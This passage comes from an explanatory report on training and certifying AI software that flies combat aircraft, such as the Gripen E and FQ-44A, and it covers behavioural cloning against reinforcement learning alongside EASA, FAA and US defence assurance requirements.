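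AIR is aimed at combat beyond visual range, where pilots are too far apart to see each other. Close-range mock dogfights between AI-flown fighters had become routine by September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Compared with close-range combat, long-range combat depends more on what the pilot infers from incomplete information and less on precise handling of the controls. The shift to long range therefore moves learned software closer to the kind of judgement that flight recordings capture worst.

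Saab, the Swedish manufacturer, has flown its own software on the Gripen E fighter in long-range scenarios. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, published in November 2026, reports that the software accumulated millions of simulated flight hours and learned by having its actions continuously evaluated against defined objectives. This describes reinforcement learning, although the report doesn't use the term. But Saab also refers to "various AI techniques", so pilot demonstrations could have contributed. The report doesn't say who defined the objectives or how well the software performed.

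Pilots had a clearer role in the Gripen E's earlier trials. Saab (2025) announced three flights with Centaur, software from the defence company Helsing. On the third flight, in June 2025, Centaur flew complex manoeuvres for the test pilot against a crewed Gripen D (TWZ, *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*).

Anduril's FQ-44A belongs to a US Air Force programme for uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports that the company's Hivemind software completed every test point on its first flight aboard the prototype in February. *FQ-44A Fury* (Karaiosifidis, 2026) reports that two of the aircraft flew coordinated manoeuvres with Hivemind over Nevada on 26 October. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air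 combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that this was the first time these uncrewed aircraft had flown in formation using the software.

Shield AI used reinforcement learning for the X-62A, but it doesn't appear to have disclosed how it trained the software for the FQ-44A. A computer-generated summary attached to Karaiosifidis's article mentions an operator on the ground who gave general instructions without continuous guidance. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot had taken control of one of the prototypes from the air earlier in October. In both cases, the person decided what the aircraft should do and left much or all of the flying to the machine.

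### Has simulation replaced demonstrations?

Simulation has largely replaced recordings of human pilots as the source of training data for close-range dogfighting software. The X-62A programme says this directly, and its software flew against human pilots without having been trained on recordings of them. Cost is one reason. Dantas and colleagues point out that data from real aircraft is scarce, expensive and, in defence work, often classified, whereas a simulator can run day and night. Shield AI reports running millions of simulated dogfights a day.

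There is little evidence for a wider claim. The Gripen E fits the pattern, but public accounts of the April intercepts, the AIR flights and the FQ-44A don't show whether those cases do. A developer could also start from a clone, improve it by reinforcement learning and advertise only the second stage.

Dogfighting is also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. Tim Grayson, a DARPA director, said in 2020 that the agency had chosen it because it was a closed problem that an algorithm could learn well, while "intuitive decision-making" was still a long way off for machines. A simulated dogfight ends with a winner, so a computer can score it. A captain's decision to turn back with 1,500 kg of fuel can't be scored until someone decides how to weigh the remaining fuel, the passengers' time and the risk.

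With reinforcement learning, whoever writes the reward therefore still has to choose the trade-off weights. The published results do not show whether these aircraft are designed to weigh fuel or their own survival, or how they do so. Pilots' recordings would in any case be a doubtful source for the weight on survival, because a pilot's caution partly reflects the value of the people aboard, and the FQ-44A carries nobody. Its owners have to decide how willing they are to lose one.

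### What civil regulators ask for

Unlike military test aircraft, airliners and air taxis need a civil regulator's approval. Civil regulators usually judge software by tracing it back to written requirements and testing it against each one. A neural network's behaviour comes largely from its training data, so regulators have had to extend their checks to that data.

The most detailed guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, calls the extra work "learning assurance". Developers must first describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which the learned part is supposed to work. They must then show that their data is complete (it covers this domain) and representative (it resembles what the aircraft will meet in service). They must also keep separate data for testing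 and give evidence that the network will perform well on inputs it has not seen.

The operational design domain is the range of conditions the engineers intend the system to handle. Learning assurance in effect requires the demonstrated range, which is whatever the pilots happened to record, to cover that domain. This would be hard for a policy that chooses routes. Suppose the domain has five quantities: fuel, wind, the distance to the storm, its strength and the distance to the nearest alternate airport. If engineers divide each into ten bands, there are 100,000 combinations, and a thousand recorded decisions could cover at most 1% of them.

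Engineers could reasonably do without data for every combination by assuming that neighbouring combinations call for the same decision. That assumption fails where the right decision changes abruptly, as it does when a detour would leave the aircraft with less than its fuel reserve.

Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If a storm and low fuel coincide on one flight in 10,000, a representative set of 20,000 flights will contain about two examples, too few to learn from. Engineers would have to add simulated cases and then show that pilots make the same decisions in a simulator as in the air.

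They could instead shrink the operational design domain until the recordings cover it, for example by excluding every flight that reaches the storm with less than 2,500 kg of fuel. This is honest and makes the data much easier to defend. But the aircraft then needs to detect when it has left the domain, and someone else has to decide what to do when it has.

EASA sorts applications by how much authority they leave to people. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 covers teams of people and machines, and Level 3 is more advanced automation. The 2024 paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning at the first two levels and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Behavioural cloning is a form of supervised learning, so it formally fits the guidance better than reinforcement learning does, although the X-62A's developers passed it over. A clone that advised a captain on routes could fall under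 Level 1, while one that flew an uncrewed aircraft with little supervision would probably fall under Level 3.

EASA began to turn this guidance into formal regulatory material in November 2025, when it opened a consultation on a proposal, NPA 2025-07. Comments were due in February 2026. The proposal dealt with the trustworthiness of AI in general, and EASA planned a second one to apply the framework to particular fields of aviation.

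The US Federal Aviation Administration has been less specific. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, sets out principles and plans but gives manufacturers no procedure for getting a cloned policy approved. The agency favours starting with lower-risk uses and building on existing safety rules. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing.

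That distinction affects any policy that improves through pilots' corrections. If engineers collect corrections, retrain the policy and install a new version, each version is a fixed system that needs its own evidence of safety. The X-62A team could upload software just before take-off and switch between versions in the air. This was a sensible way to learn quickly on a research aircraft with safety pilots aboard, but an airline could not experiment this way with passengers aboard.

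Both regulators expect to draw on ARP6983/ED-324, an industry standard that the standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been writing together. It describes a development process that runs from setting requirements for the learned part, through managing its data, to testing the finished software. The standard was still a draft in late 2025. Its first edition concentrates on supervised learning completed before the aircraft enters service, so it too leaves out software that learns in flight.

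### What US defence policy asks for

The US Department of Defense has its own rules for autonomy, which focus on weapons. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires developers of autonomous weapon systems to verify the software and test the whole system under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. They must test again after significant changes, including those that come from machine learning. The design must also let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

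Under the department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, each system should also have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested for those uses throughout its life. These defined uses resemble EASA's operational design domain, but the principles give less detail than EASA does on how to show that training data covers them.

Realistic tests against opponents who adapt are hard for a clone to pass. An opponent who discovers that the policy always turns left at a certain distance can exploit this, perhaps by drawing the aircraft into states that the pilots never demonstrated. Developers use reinforcement learning against a varied league of opponents partly to address this problem, but the league contains only opponents that they thought to create.

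Testing also has to make up for the lack of mathematical proof. According to the department's 2024 statement on the X-62A, the team had developed ways to train and test compliance with safety and ethical requirements "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy". The team could at least define compliance, because limits such as the minimum altitude were already expressed as numbers.

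### When the only requirement is to fly like the pilot

A policy trained on demonstrations often has no such numbers to be tested against. Engineers use demonstrations because nobody has managed to write the judgement down, but approval depends on a written standard. A tester can check whether an aircraft lands with at least 300 kg of fuel. It is harder to check whether a policy decides as an experienced captain would, because captains differ and the same captain may decide differently on another day.

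Many other uses of supervised learning avoid this difficulty. If a network has to find a runway in a camera image, the runway is either there or not, and people can check the label. In a pilot's recording, the label is only what the pilot did, which may have been a mistake or one of several good choices.

Measuring how often a clone agrees with pilots doesn't show whether its choices are safe. Suppose two captains, given the same cases, choose the same route 85% of the time. A clone that agrees with one of them 85% of the time is as close to that captain as the other captain is. But the remaining 15% could all be choices between two safe routes, or it could include every case in which the clone lands with only 100 kg of fuel left. Testers would have to examine the disagreements one by one and judge them by some standard other than what the pilot did.

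Engineers can supply part of that standard by setting requirements for the clone, such as a minimum fuel reserve, a minimum distance from storms and a maximum bank angle, and testing whether it ever breaks them. A run-time monitor can enforce the same limits in flight. These measures would establish that the clone stays within the limits, but not that it chooses well among the options they allow. The direct route and the detour might both meet every requirement even if the aircraft is four times as likely to be lost on one as on the other.

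Shield AI's pilots closed one such gap by turning their discomfort into a rule about closing speed, which engineers could train the software to follow and a tester could check. If pilots could state every judgement as a rule, engineers would not need to copy them. Demonstrations are most needed for the judgements that pilots cannot yet state as rules, so a regulator has the least to check in that part of the policy.
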